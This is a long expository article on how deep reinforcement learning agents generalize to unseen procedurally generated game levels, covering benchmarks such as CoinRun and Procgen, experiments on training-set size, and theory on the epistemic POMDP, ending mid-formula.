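# Generalization in deep reinforcement learning agents trained on procedurally generated levels and tasks

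## How reinforcement learning agents are tested on levels and tasks they have not seen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. An agent generalizes when it does well in situations that its training did not include. Researchers have long favoured video games for testing agents because games provide a score and losing does no harm. Between about 2018 and 2023, a series of studies tested whether agents' game-playing skill extended beyond the maps and goals they had practised on. Most of these studies generated levels or tasks by algorithm, trained agents on some of them, and tested the agents on others.

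### Agents, policies and training

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is what it acts in. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their agent recent screen images at each step, let it choose among the legal joystick actions, and based its reward on the change in the game score. An episode is one full run of the game, which ends, for instance, when the player loses the last life.

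A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent observes. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes these probabilities from pixels. (The network of Mnih and colleagues instead estimated the future reward for each action, and the agent mostly took the action with the highest estimate.) Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

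Studies of generated levels usually train agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between collecting a batch of play with the current policy and making several passes over that batch to raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Large changes often make the policy much worse, so a clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as a fifth, in one round.

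### Training and testing on the same Atari games

For most of the 2010s, the standard benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform that runs several dozen Atari 2600 games. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of seven games, with the same design and settings, and the networks beat a human expert on three. This was good evidence that the learning method was general, but not that any agent was, since, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for one game could not play another well.

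Researchers trained and tested each network on the same game. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) described this practice as customary, but objected that it offers little insight into generalization. In most other machine learning, systems are tested on examples they have not seen.

The practice is especially harmful on Atari because almost all the games are deterministic. An episode always begins in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same result, so a program can score well by memorizing a good sequence of button presses. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) measured how well memorization works, using a deliberately crude program named the Brute. The Brute stores every course of play it has tried in a tree, replays the best one found so far, and occasionally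 inserts a random action to look for something better. It cannot apply what it has stored to a situation it has not reached before.

They then ran the Brute and DQN, the neural network method of Mnih and colleagues, with "sticky actions". A quarter of the time, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of using the new one, which is enough to disrupt a memorized sequence. The scores below are averages over the last 100 episodes of training on 50 million frames.

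| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In the deterministic versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN by memorizing action sequences. A high score on those games therefore doesn't show whether an agent has real skill or has only memorized what to do. With sticky actions, the Brute's scores fell sharply while DQN's barely changed, so DQN was evidently responding to the screen rather than repeating a fixed sequence.

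Sticky actions soon became a common setting, and *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, switched them on by default. But they rule out only the crudest kind of memorization. An agent that reacts to the screen may still have learned reactions that work only on the few screens it keeps seeing. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues made this criticism in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and supported it with an experiment that imitated the Atari set-up. They trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the episode. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the order was shuffled at test time, they showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. They had rarely got past the twentieth level in training, so part of this failure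 may come from the small number of levels rather than their fixed order, but Atari agents face both problems.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered the memory of Atari games to produce variants that should be no harder for a person. In Pong, for example, the computer opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, and earlier work had found that agents use the paddle's position to judge where the ball is. One variant freezes the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent, which removes this clue without changing the agent's task. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard deep learning agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games tested, each with one variant. Human players, after practising the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, improved on 13.

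The experimenters picked 15 variants on which most agents were already failing and people were expected to cope, so these are not a fair sample. On a wider set of about thirty variants, every agent's performance still dropped, though IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert humans. These results suggest that shortcuts of this kind are common in Atari agents and that ordinary Atari scores do not reveal them. Blüml and colleagues also report that benchmarks still typically train and test agents in identical environments, despite much criticism of this practice.

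### Seeds, contexts and unseen levels

Testing whether an agent generalizes requires many levels that it did not train on, which procedural generation can supply. A level generator is a program that takes a number, called the seed, and uses it to make all the random choices in a level, including the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies appear. The same seed always produces the same level, and different seeds almost always produce different ones. An experimenter can therefore train an agent on seeds 1 to 500, for example, and test it on others. CoinRun (2018) and Procgen (2020), two OpenAI benchmarks with generated levels, made this kind of test routine. CoinRun has 2³² possible seeds, about four billion.

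(Papers in this field also use "seed" for the random number that starts a training run. A result "averaged over three seeds" usually means that the researchers trained three agents from scratch, and says nothing about how many levels there were.)

The contextual Markov decision process formally describes this setting. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the version that later papers tend to cite. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a single environment by its states, actions, dynamics (the rule for how actions change the state), and reward. The contextual kind describes a family of environments by adding a variable *c*, the context, which picks one member of the family. The context is the level's seed in a generated game, and it may be a list of parameters such as gravity and friction in a physics simulation.

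At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context from a probability distribution *p(c)* and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. The context can affect the starting position, the dynamics, the images on the screen and the reward, but not the set of available actions. Often the agent does not receive the context itself. For example, it sees the level but not the seed that generated it.

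An agent trains on contexts from a set *C*<sub>train</sub> and is tested on contexts from a set *C*<sub>test</sub>. *R*(π, *C*) is the average total reward per episode that a policy π earns on contexts from *C*. The aim is to maximize *R*(π, *C*<sub>test</sub>) while training only on *C*<sub>train</sub>. In one common Procgen setup, *C*<sub>train</sub> is a fixed set of 200 seeds and *C*<sub>test</sub> is every seed the generator accepts. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) applies the same formalism to simulated worlds that differ in their physics, with one distribution of contexts for training and another for evaluation.

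A test's difficulty depends on how its levels or tasks relate to those used in training. If an agent trains on 200 random seeds and is tested on the full range, both sets come from the same generator, and the unseen levels resemble the seen ones. An out-of-distribution test uses levels or tasks that the training process could never, or almost never, have produced. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and varies gravity over the same range while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines familiar values in a new way. A test with friction at 0.2 uses a value outside the training range, and Kirk and colleagues see no reason to expect standard methods to cope with entirely unseen values.

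Seeds alone do not permit this sort of test, because nobody can tell from a seed whether its level has wide gaps or many enemies. In a purely seed-based game, the experimenter can change little besides the number of training levels. Kirk and colleagues regard this as the main weakness of procedural generation as a research tool, and recommend environments that combine it with settings the researcher can control directly.

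### The generalization gap

The most common measure of overfitting to the training levels is the generalization gap, the average score on training levels minus the average score on unseen levels:

GenGap(π) = *R*(π, *C*<sub>train</sub>) − *R*(π, *C*<sub>test</sub>)

A hypothetical agent that averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on unseen ones has a generalization gap of 3 points. The older Atari practice used the same levels for training and testing, so the gap was zero by definition and did not measure generalization.

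An agent can have a small gap between its training and test scores only because it does badly on both sets of levels. For example, an agent that presses buttons at random might average 1 point on the training levels and 1 point on the unseen ones, for a gap of 0. Cobbe and colleagues found small gaps for this reason in some of the Procgen games. The gap can also be misleading if the test levels are easier or harder than the training levels, or if the two sets use different reward scales.

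There is still a case for reporting the generalization gap, which is the training score minus the test score. Someone who plans to use an agent in a new place may prefer a modest agent whose performance holds steady to a higher-scoring one whose performance drops sharply, because the first is more predictable. Kirk and colleagues accept this argument, but they advise looking first at the score on unseen levels and treating the gap as a supplement, useful for breaking ties between agents with similar test scores. This seems right, because a method can shrink the gap by lowering the training score without raising the test score.

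### Zero-shot tests, practice attempts and fine-tuning

Experiments also differ in how much practice or further training the agent gets on the unseen level or task. In a zero-shot test, the agent's weights stay fixed after training, and it is scored from its first episode. Most work on generated levels uses zero-shot tests.

Other experiments give the agent a few practice attempts. Its weights still do not change, but its memory carries over from one attempt to the next, so an agent that finds a door locked on the first attempt can go elsewhere on the second. Meta-reinforcement learning trains agents on many tasks to improve in this way.

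Fine-tuning resumes training on the new task and updates the agent's weights. A benchmark released shortly before CoinRun and based on the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games allowed agents a million time steps of fine-tuning on each test.

A zero-shot test can still include practice. The definition in Kirk and colleagues forbids only learning from one episode to the next, so a zero-shot agent can use its memory within an episode. Experimenters choose how long episodes last, and if the agent has time to fail, return to the start and try again, its zero-shot score may reflect a fair amount of practice.

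The right test depends on how the agent will be used. Kirk and colleagues defend the zero-shot test because reinforcement learning agents often learn too slowly, and make too many dangerous mistakes, to be trained after deployment. Inspectors also need to check a fixed policy only once, rather than after every update. But people rarely master a new game on the first try, and an agent that needed three attempts at an unfamiliar task would still be impressive. Scores from zero-shot tests can't be compared directly with scores from tests that allow further learning, because success after a million steps of fine-tuning shows only that earlier training gave the agent a useful start, not that it already had the skill.

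### Breadth in levels, tasks and domains

The contextual framework treats every difference between environments as a difference in context. This is mathematically convenient, and some papers use "context" and "task" as synonyms, as *Explore-Go* (2024) does explicitly. Distinguishing three kinds of variety helps in working out how varied an agent's training needs to be.

Breadth in levels means many instances of one game with one goal. In every level of CoinRun, the player must run to the right, avoid obstacles and collect a coin, and only the course changes. Breadth in tasks means the goal and rules change as well, so what earns reward in one task may earn nothing in another, even on the same map. An example is XLand, a simulated 3D world that DeepMind built in 2021. Breadth in domains means families of tasks that differ in look, controls and dynamics all at once. For example, DeepMind trained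 a single network, Gato, both to play Atari games and to stack blocks with a robot arm.

Testing agents on new levels, new tasks and new domains raises different technical problems. An agent that faces many tasks usually needs some indication of the current goal, since no single policy could otherwise do well on all of them. A test on a new task is therefore partly a test of whether the agent can interpret that indication. The formalism fits poorly when there are many domains, because it assumes one fixed set of actions, and a joystick and a robot arm do not share one. Procgen contains 16 different games, but in the standard experiments each agent trains on only one, so the experiments test whether a finding about levels holds in different games, not whether a single agent can generalize across games.

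The available benchmarks, too, vary the starting state more often than the reward. Kirk and colleagues catalogued 55 environments suitable for testing generalization. The starting state, which includes the layout of a level, varied in 42 of them. The reward varied in 20, but never by itself, so researchers had no ready-made environment for measuring the effect of varied goals separately from that of varied maps.

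Levels, tasks and domains are therefore different kinds of breadth, and evidence that an agent needs a thousand of one is little guide to how many it needs of the others. The questions are how much of each kind an agent needs before its skill holds up on levels, tasks or domains it has never met, and how far each kind of experiment can answer this.

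## Experiments that vary the number of training levels

The most direct way to find out how many levels an agent needs to generalize is to train separate agents on different numbers of levels and test them all on levels that none of them trained on. Several groups did this in 2018. They used generated levels because commercial games contain too few, as researchers at OpenAI found that year with *Sonic the Hedgehog*.

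### Sonic, with 47 training levels

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Sonic benchmark, which uses 58 handmade levels from three Sonic games, with 11 held back for testing. Each game is divided into zones with their own artwork and objects. Most zones contain several acts, which share the artwork but differ in layout. The test levels all came from zones with more than one act, so an agent had usually seen their objects in training and only the layout was new.

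An agent earns up to 9,000 points in proportion to how far it gets through a level, and up to 1,000 more for speed. It may play and learn on each test level for a million time steps, about 18 hours of game time, and its score is the average over all episodes in that period.

PPO scored 1,489 when it learned each test level from scratch. It scored 3,128 when it first trained on all 47 training levels together and was then fine-tuned on each test level, so the earlier training helped. But Rainbow, a refinement of DQN, scored 2,749 from scratch, so training on the 47 levels improved PPO's score by not much more than switching to a better learning method did. Four people who practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour averaged 7,438.

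Nichol and colleagues also tracked the zero-shot score. It rose during the first few million steps of joint training and then hardly moved, although training went on for hundreds of millions of steps and the agent kept improving on its training levels. The agent seems to have been learning those 47 particular levels, but it did not learn them very well, since its final average on them was 5,084 out of a possible 9,000 to 10,000. Because the experiment used only one size of training set, it can't show whether the agent needed more levels or whether Sonic was too hard for it.

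### Memorizing mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, each a small grid maze, and tested them on other mazes. The agent collects objects with a positive reward and avoids objects with a negative one. The highest possible total reward in any maze was 2.1.

On the simplest type of maze, the best agents scored 2.1 on their training levels regardless of how many there were, so training scores did not show how well the agents generalized. On unseen mazes, they scored −0.1 after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

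They then measured how much an agent can memorize. In each training maze, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with some probability, using the maze's seed to keep the flips the same on every visit. When that probability is one half, an object's appearance carries no information about whether it is good or bad, so an agent can score well only by remembering which objects to collect in each maze. Agents trained on 1,000 of these mazes scored 2.0 in training, and those trained on 10,000 scored 1.2. Both scored about −0.1 on ordinary unseen mazes. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test with randomized rewards on a simulated throwing task. Their agents could also memorize the training set perfectly while failing on the test set.

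Sticky actions had revealed the Brute's memorization on Atari, but they did not reveal memorization in these agents. Zhang and colleagues tested the overfitted agents on their training mazes with a quarter of the actions sticky, with random starting positions, or with both, and the agents kept their high scores. Using the same randomness during training did not prevent memorization either, though random starts slightly raised scores on unseen levels. A sticky action moves the agent only a step or so off its path, and these agents had also learned what to do from neighbouring positions. This kind of memorization can be detected only by testing agents on unseen levels.

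The number of mazes needed also depended on the network. The scores above come from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and so respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears. Networks without this property also scored 2.1 in training on 1,000 ordinary mazes, but scored only 1.6 on unseen ones, compared with 2.0 for the convolutional networks.

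### CoinRun

Experiments also varied the number of training levels in CoinRun, a game with moving obstacles and richer images. The character starts at the far left of the level, and the only source of reward is a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. An episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear.

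Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on nine sets of levels. Eight sets contained between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth was unlimited, with a new random seed for every episode. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million time steps, and the agent with unlimited levels played about two million levels in that time. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with newly generated training sets, so that the result would not depend on a single draw of levels. They scored each agent zero-shot over 10,000 episodes.

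They ran all these experiments with two networks. The smaller one has three convolutional layers and comes from the Atari work of Mnih and colleagues. The larger one is a deeper convolutional network designed for the IMPALA agent. The table gives the percentage of levels solved for six of the nine training sets.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Gap | Larger network, training | Larger network, unseen | Gap |
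|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

With 100 levels, the small network solved 99.45% of its training levels and 66.79% of unseen ones, a gap of 32.66 percentage points. The gap was still almost 12 points at 4,000 levels. Earlier studies of transfer had generally used far fewer than 4,000 levels.

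The gap between training and test scores can be misleading on its own, because it narrows both when agents play better on unseen levels and when their training scores fall. Between 100 and 4,000 training levels, the small network's gap shrank by about 21 points, 12 from better play on unseen levels and 9 from a lower training score. The larger network's gap shrank by 31 points over the same range, and 29 of those came from better play on unseen levels.

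The choice of network mattered about as much as the number of levels. After training on 500 levels, the larger network solved 80.25% of unseen levels, while the small one solved 78.35% after training on 4,000. That difference is not much bigger than the variation between repeats, so it's safer to call the two results about equal, but one agent had eight times as many levels as the other. A more striking comparison comes from a row omitted above. With 2,000 levels, the larger network solved 90.92% of unseen levels, which is about as good as the small network ever got, even with unlimited levels. So "CoinRun takes about 4,000 levels" is only true of one network, trained in one way. (Regularization, a family of techniques for discouraging memorization, also raised the unseen score without adding levels, and a later section covers it.)

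At 100 levels, however, the two networks did equally badly, because the training set had too little variety for the larger network to benefit from its size.

The agent trained on just 100 levels scored 67% on unseen levels, but much of that score may require little skill. When Cobbe and colleagues later included CoinRun in Procgen, they trained an agent with its view of the screen blanked out, and it still earned half the maximum score. The Procgen version differs somewhat from the original, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

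### Harder mazes and platforms

Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more games. Both require the agent to remember where it has been, so the researchers gave the larger network an LSTM, which carries information from one time step to the next.

In RandomMazes, the agent searches for a goal in a square maze 3 to 25 cells wide and sees only the 9-by-9 patch around itself. With 1,000 training mazes, the average score was 92.09 in training and 68.13 on unseen mazes. With 16,000, the averages were 99.19 and 87.49, a gap of 11.70 points, whereas the larger network on CoinRun had almost no gap with the same number of training levels. The gap in RandomMazes fell to 5.55 points with 32,000 mazes and 0.93 with 64,000.

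These mazes need more training levels than CoinRun, even though they contain no enemies and nothing to jump over. Not all mazes need tens of thousands of levels, since 1,000 were nearly enough for the best agents of Zhang and colleagues on their simplest type of maze. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that memory is part of the difficulty, and wonder whether a different kind of memory network would generalize better than an LSTM.

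CoinRun-Platforms has larger levels, with several coins scattered across platforms and monsters patrolling the level. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting all of them earns another 9. The agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps. Because the game is much harder, each agent trained for two billion time steps. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Training levels | Training score | Unseen score | Gap |
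|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 | 11.82 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 | 6.42 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 | 1.45 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 | 0.33 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 | 0.02 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 | 0.09 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 | −0.03 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 | 0.07 |

An agent needs about 6,400 training levels to play unseen levels as well as familiar ones. But its score on unseen levels kept rising with more training levels, from 11.38 with 6,400 to 15.89 with an unlimited number. Playing well therefore took far more training levels than closing the gap between familiar and unseen levels.

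### Why training scores can rise with more levels

As the number of training levels in CoinRun-Platforms increased, training scores first fell from 14.04 to 10.36 and then rose to 15.96. The fall is expected, because neural networks usually perform worse on a larger training set, which has more to fit. The rise is odd, since the agent had more levels to learn and no more training time.

Agents trained on more levels can also score higher on the training levels themselves, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to an implicit curriculum. The generated levels vary in difficulty, even though nobody sorts them. An agent that starts by pressing buttons more or less at random will sometimes collect a reward in an easy level, which teaches it a skill such as jumping onto a platform. In a harder level, the same skill may take it far enough to find a reward that random play would never have reached.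 An agent trained on 100 levels can learn a separate set of reactions for each one, which are little help elsewhere, but an agent trained on 100,000 levels gains more from skills that work in many of them. Those skills then help it solve training levels that it could not otherwise have solved.

The Procgen experiments, described below, found the same rise in many games, and one of the experiments supports this account. For each of eight games, Cobbe and colleagues hand-picked one hard level in which random play would almost never earn a reward. PPO trained on that level alone for 200 million steps and scored zero in all eight games, although it makes progress in them when it trains on the full range of levels. They conclude that variety can make exploration easier. But the experiment removed the variety and the easy levels together, so it does not show which mattered. A cleaner test would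 keep the number of levels the same but use only hard ones.

If the account is right, extra levels make memorization less useful and give the agent an easier way to learn skills that it would have trouble learning from hard levels alone. A curve of scores on unseen levels against the number of training levels combines both effects, so it doesn't measure only how well the agent's skills generalize.

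### Procgen's sixteen games

Three games are too few to establish a general pattern, and Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen, a set of 16 games, partly to provide more. In Miner the player digs for diamonds under falling boulders, in Heist it collects coloured keys to open locks in a maze, and in BigFish it eats smaller fish while avoiding larger ones. Procgen also includes a harder version of CoinRun that no longer displays the character's speed. All the games use the same image size and set of 15 actions, so one training program can run any of them.

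For every game, the researchers trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on the full range of levels. They did four runs for each set, each lasting 200 million time steps. In almost every game, agents trained on the small sets overfitted badly. Closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

This is the broadest evidence on the number of levels. Its main figure is that closing the generalization gap took up to 10,000 levels, which is the upper end across the games, not an average. The score on unseen levels may still rise after the gap closes, as in CoinRun-Platforms.

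In this sweep, a single run took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, so testing each training-set size with four runs on each of 16 games took around 1,500 processor-hours. Cobbe and colleagues considered this impractical as a routine test and recommended training on 500 levels instead, which is near the point where agents begin to generalize. For the easy version of the games, which needs only about an eighth of the computing, they recommended 200 levels and 25 million time steps. Many later papers use 200 levels. That number is small enough to make overfitting visible with the computing available to most laboratories, and is not an estimate of how many levels are enough for generalization.

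The fixed-order experiment described in the previous section also used the easy version. Its agents encountered only about 20 levels and trained on the early ones far more than the rest. Since agents generalize badly even from 100 levels in random order, the failure of the fixed-order agents is unsurprising. Measuring how much harm the fixed order itself does would require comparing them with agents trained on the same levels in random order.

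### Later counts, up to 2026

Later work has treated the benefit of more training levels as settled. *DRED* (2024), a paper on choosing which levels to train on, describes it as extensively demonstrated and looks for ways to narrow the generalization gap without adding levels. Procgen studies tend to fix the number of levels and compare learning methods. *Impoola* (2025) uses 200 levels for the easy games and 1,000 for the hard ones. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on seeds 0 to 199 and tests on seeds from 200 upwards. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses 200 levels, and reports significant differences between PPO's training and test scores in all the games. This confirms that 200 levels are too few for PPO, but does not retest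 the figure of 10,000.

Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated Super Mario Bros. levels and tested them on 1,000 others. They trained three kinds of agent, which differed only in their rewards. All three earned points for progressing through the level and for finishing it. The "runner" earned nothing else, the "killer" got a bonus for defeating enemies, and the "collector" got one for picking up coins and other items. The table gives the percentage of test levels that each agent won.

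| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

Training on more levels generally helped, and it helped a lot up to 10,000 levels. Beyond that, the runner levelled off, the collector kept improving, and the killer got worse. All three agents had the same levels, network and length of training, so the number of levels an agent can use also depends on its reward. Arimura and colleagues therefore conclude that there is no single saturation point.

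The study gave an agent ten attempts at each level and counted one success as a win. Under this rule, an agent with a one-in-five chance on every attempt would win 89% of levels, so the win rates aren't comparable to CoinRun's, which come from single attempts. The study also doesn't report scores on the training levels, so readers can't calculate a generalization gap. Even with 50,000 training levels and ten attempts per test level, the best agent failed on about one test level in seven.

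Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that a generalization gap means little unless one knows what random play would score on the same levels. He trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games, mostly for 8 million steps, a third of the usual length. In Heist, the agents scored 2.88 on unseen levels and random play scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. When he extended training to 25 million steps, the score on the training levels reached 6.94, about twice that of random play, but the score on unseen levels did not change. Training on 200 levels of Heist therefore gave no measurable benefit on unseen levels, and longer training only widened the gap.

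Keshari also found that the result can depend on whether the tester samples actions from the policy's probabilities or always takes the most likely action. In Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. The agents were trained only briefly, and their policies often did not yet strongly favor one action, so the difference might well be smaller after a full run. Keshari also audited twelve sets of published Procgen code and found that all eleven that test on unseen levels use sampling for agents of this type, usually without an explicit choice. The older Procgen level counts are therefore probably consistent with one another on this point, but anyone comparing counts between papers should check it first.

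### Limits of counting levels

The number of training levels needed to nearly close the generalization gap varies widely between games. It was about 1,000 in the simplest mazes of Zhang and colleagues, 4,000 in CoinRun with the larger network, 6,400 in CoinRun-Platforms and 64,000 in RandomMazes. None of these experiments shows how to predict this number for a new game. Because each agent played only one game, the results cover the effect of training on more levels, but not on more games.

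The length of training is fixed, so agents with more levels get more variety but less practice on each one, which also complicates the comparisons. If every CoinRun agent played about two million episodes, as the one with unlimited levels did, then an agent with 100 levels played each about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels played each about 125 times. Having less practice on each level did no visible harm in CoinRun. Arimura and colleagues suggest that it may explain why the killer in Mario got worse at 50,000 levels, because fighting enemies is risky and may take more practice to learn. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agents had not finished learning after two billion steps. With unlimited levels, the average score was 16 at that point and rose to 20 after about six billion steps. The scores in the last rows of that table may therefore reflect the length of training as much as the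 number of levels.

Counting levels is also a crude way to measure variety. Two seeds may produce levels that differ only in the background, or levels that require quite different skills, but the count is two in either case. Arimura and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the number of levels without measuring their diversity. A thousand levels from a generator with highly varied output could improve generalization more than a hundred thousand from a repetitive one. None of these experiments can rule this out, because each compares larger and smaller samples from the same generator.

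The test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, although the Mario test set includes only levels with more than 10 coins and more than 10 enemies. When the gap between training and test performance closes, the agent has learned what the generator's levels have in common, which may include regularities that the designers never meant it to rely on. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is at the far right of all four billion possible levels. An agent that looks for the coin would get the same score on every level as an agent that just runs to the right, past the obstacles. A later experiment distinguished between the two by moving the coin.

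## What theory says about how many environments are needed

The experiments above measured how many levels particular games need, but they can't predict the number for a new game. Theoretical work tries to derive that number from assumptions about the environments. It explains why training on a few levels can teach the wrong behaviour, and it proves that no number of levels is enough for every problem. But when its formulas give a number, it is usually far larger than those measured in experiments.

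### Why the best policy in training can be wrong on new levels

In ordinary machine learning, a rule that does best on the training examples usually does well on new examples from the same distribution. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that in reinforcement learning, choosing the policy that does best on the training levels can fail even when the test levels come from the same distribution.

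Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek. Until the robot has seen enough maps to read more than 95% of unfamiliar ones correctly, peeking is the best policy for new zoos, even though it is never the best policy in training.

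Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar conflict in CoinRun. They compare it to speedrunning, in which a player who has memorized a level takes a running jump because they know the landing point is safe. An agent can do the same if it recognizes the level, perhaps from its background or because no other training level has two enemies before the first platform.

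One agent trained on 500 levels and another on unlimited levels. Out of a maximum score of 10, the first agent scored 9.74 on the 500 levels and the second scored 9.14. On unseen levels, the first scored 7.47 and the second 9.05. In the 500 levels, where episodes lasted 45 to 50 steps, the second agent took about five more steps on average to reach the coin, though this difference varied a lot between levels. Maximizing the training score would not have selected the second agent's more cautious policy, even though it did better on unseen levels.

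### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues describe the agent's situation at test time as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an environment whose full state the agent cannot see. What happens in the training levels is consistent with many possible worlds, which differ in how the unseen levels behave. Each world has a probability before training (its prior), and the training levels make some worlds more likely and others less. In the "epistemic POMDP", named for the agent's lack of knowledge, each episode draws a world according to the updated probabilities, and the agent plays without knowing which one it is in. The agent may see everything on the screen, as the robot sees the whole map, and still not know how the level will behave.

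If the prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected score in this imaginary game equals its expected score at test time. The best policy for new levels is therefore one that performs well under uncertainty about which world it is in.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which an agent sees a small picture of clothing and guesses which of ten labels it has. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. They trained DQN on 10,000 pictures. The best policy for a training picture is to name the right label immediately, so training does not reward learning a second choice. On a new picture, DQN either guesses correctly at once or repeats the same wrong answer until it runs out of guesses.

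Suppose that, given the training pictures, a new picture has an 80% chance of being a shirt, a 15% chance of being a coat and a 5% chance of being a dress. An agent that keeps guessing "shirt" will make 20 wrong guesses if the picture is a coat or a dress, for an average of 4. An agent that tries "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" will make one wrong guess if it is a coat and two if it is a dress, for an average of 0.25. The table adds two other strategies.

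| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 4.0 |
| Guess "shirt", then pick at random from all ten labels | 1.8 |
| Pick at random every time, with the best fixed probabilities | 1.3 |
| Rule out each wrong answer and try the next most likely | 0.25 |

Ruling out answers is the best possible strategy. An agent without memory can't do this, so its best option is to guess at random, giving each label a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. In the experiment, DQN had the same training score as two variants that followed the second and fourth strategies, but it did worse than both on new pictures.

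An agent that always repeats itself would have to get 98.75% of new pictures right on its first guess to average 0.25 wrong guesses, while an agent that rules out answers needs only 80%. The amount of training data an agent needs therefore depends partly on what it does after a mistake. Memory helps an agent recover from mistakes, but it can also help the agent recognize its training levels, as Bertran and colleagues point out. Training on a small set of levels rewards this recognition.

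A policy can even be optimal in 99% of the possible worlds and still do worse than random play. For example, suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of worlds and loses 199 in the rest, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action loses 1 point per step on average, and choosing at random between the two loses only half a point. This is a deliberately extreme case, and the difficulty disappears if a single policy is best in every possible world. Still, when Ghosh and colleagues trained PPO on 50 levels of Procgen's Maze, its score on unseen levels fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy. That fits their account, though it doesn't rule out other kinds of overfitting. (A later section covers the training method they built on this idea.)

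### Bounds on the generalization gap

Other theoretical work derives an upper limit on the generalization gap from the number of training levels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple version. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in a set Π satisfies

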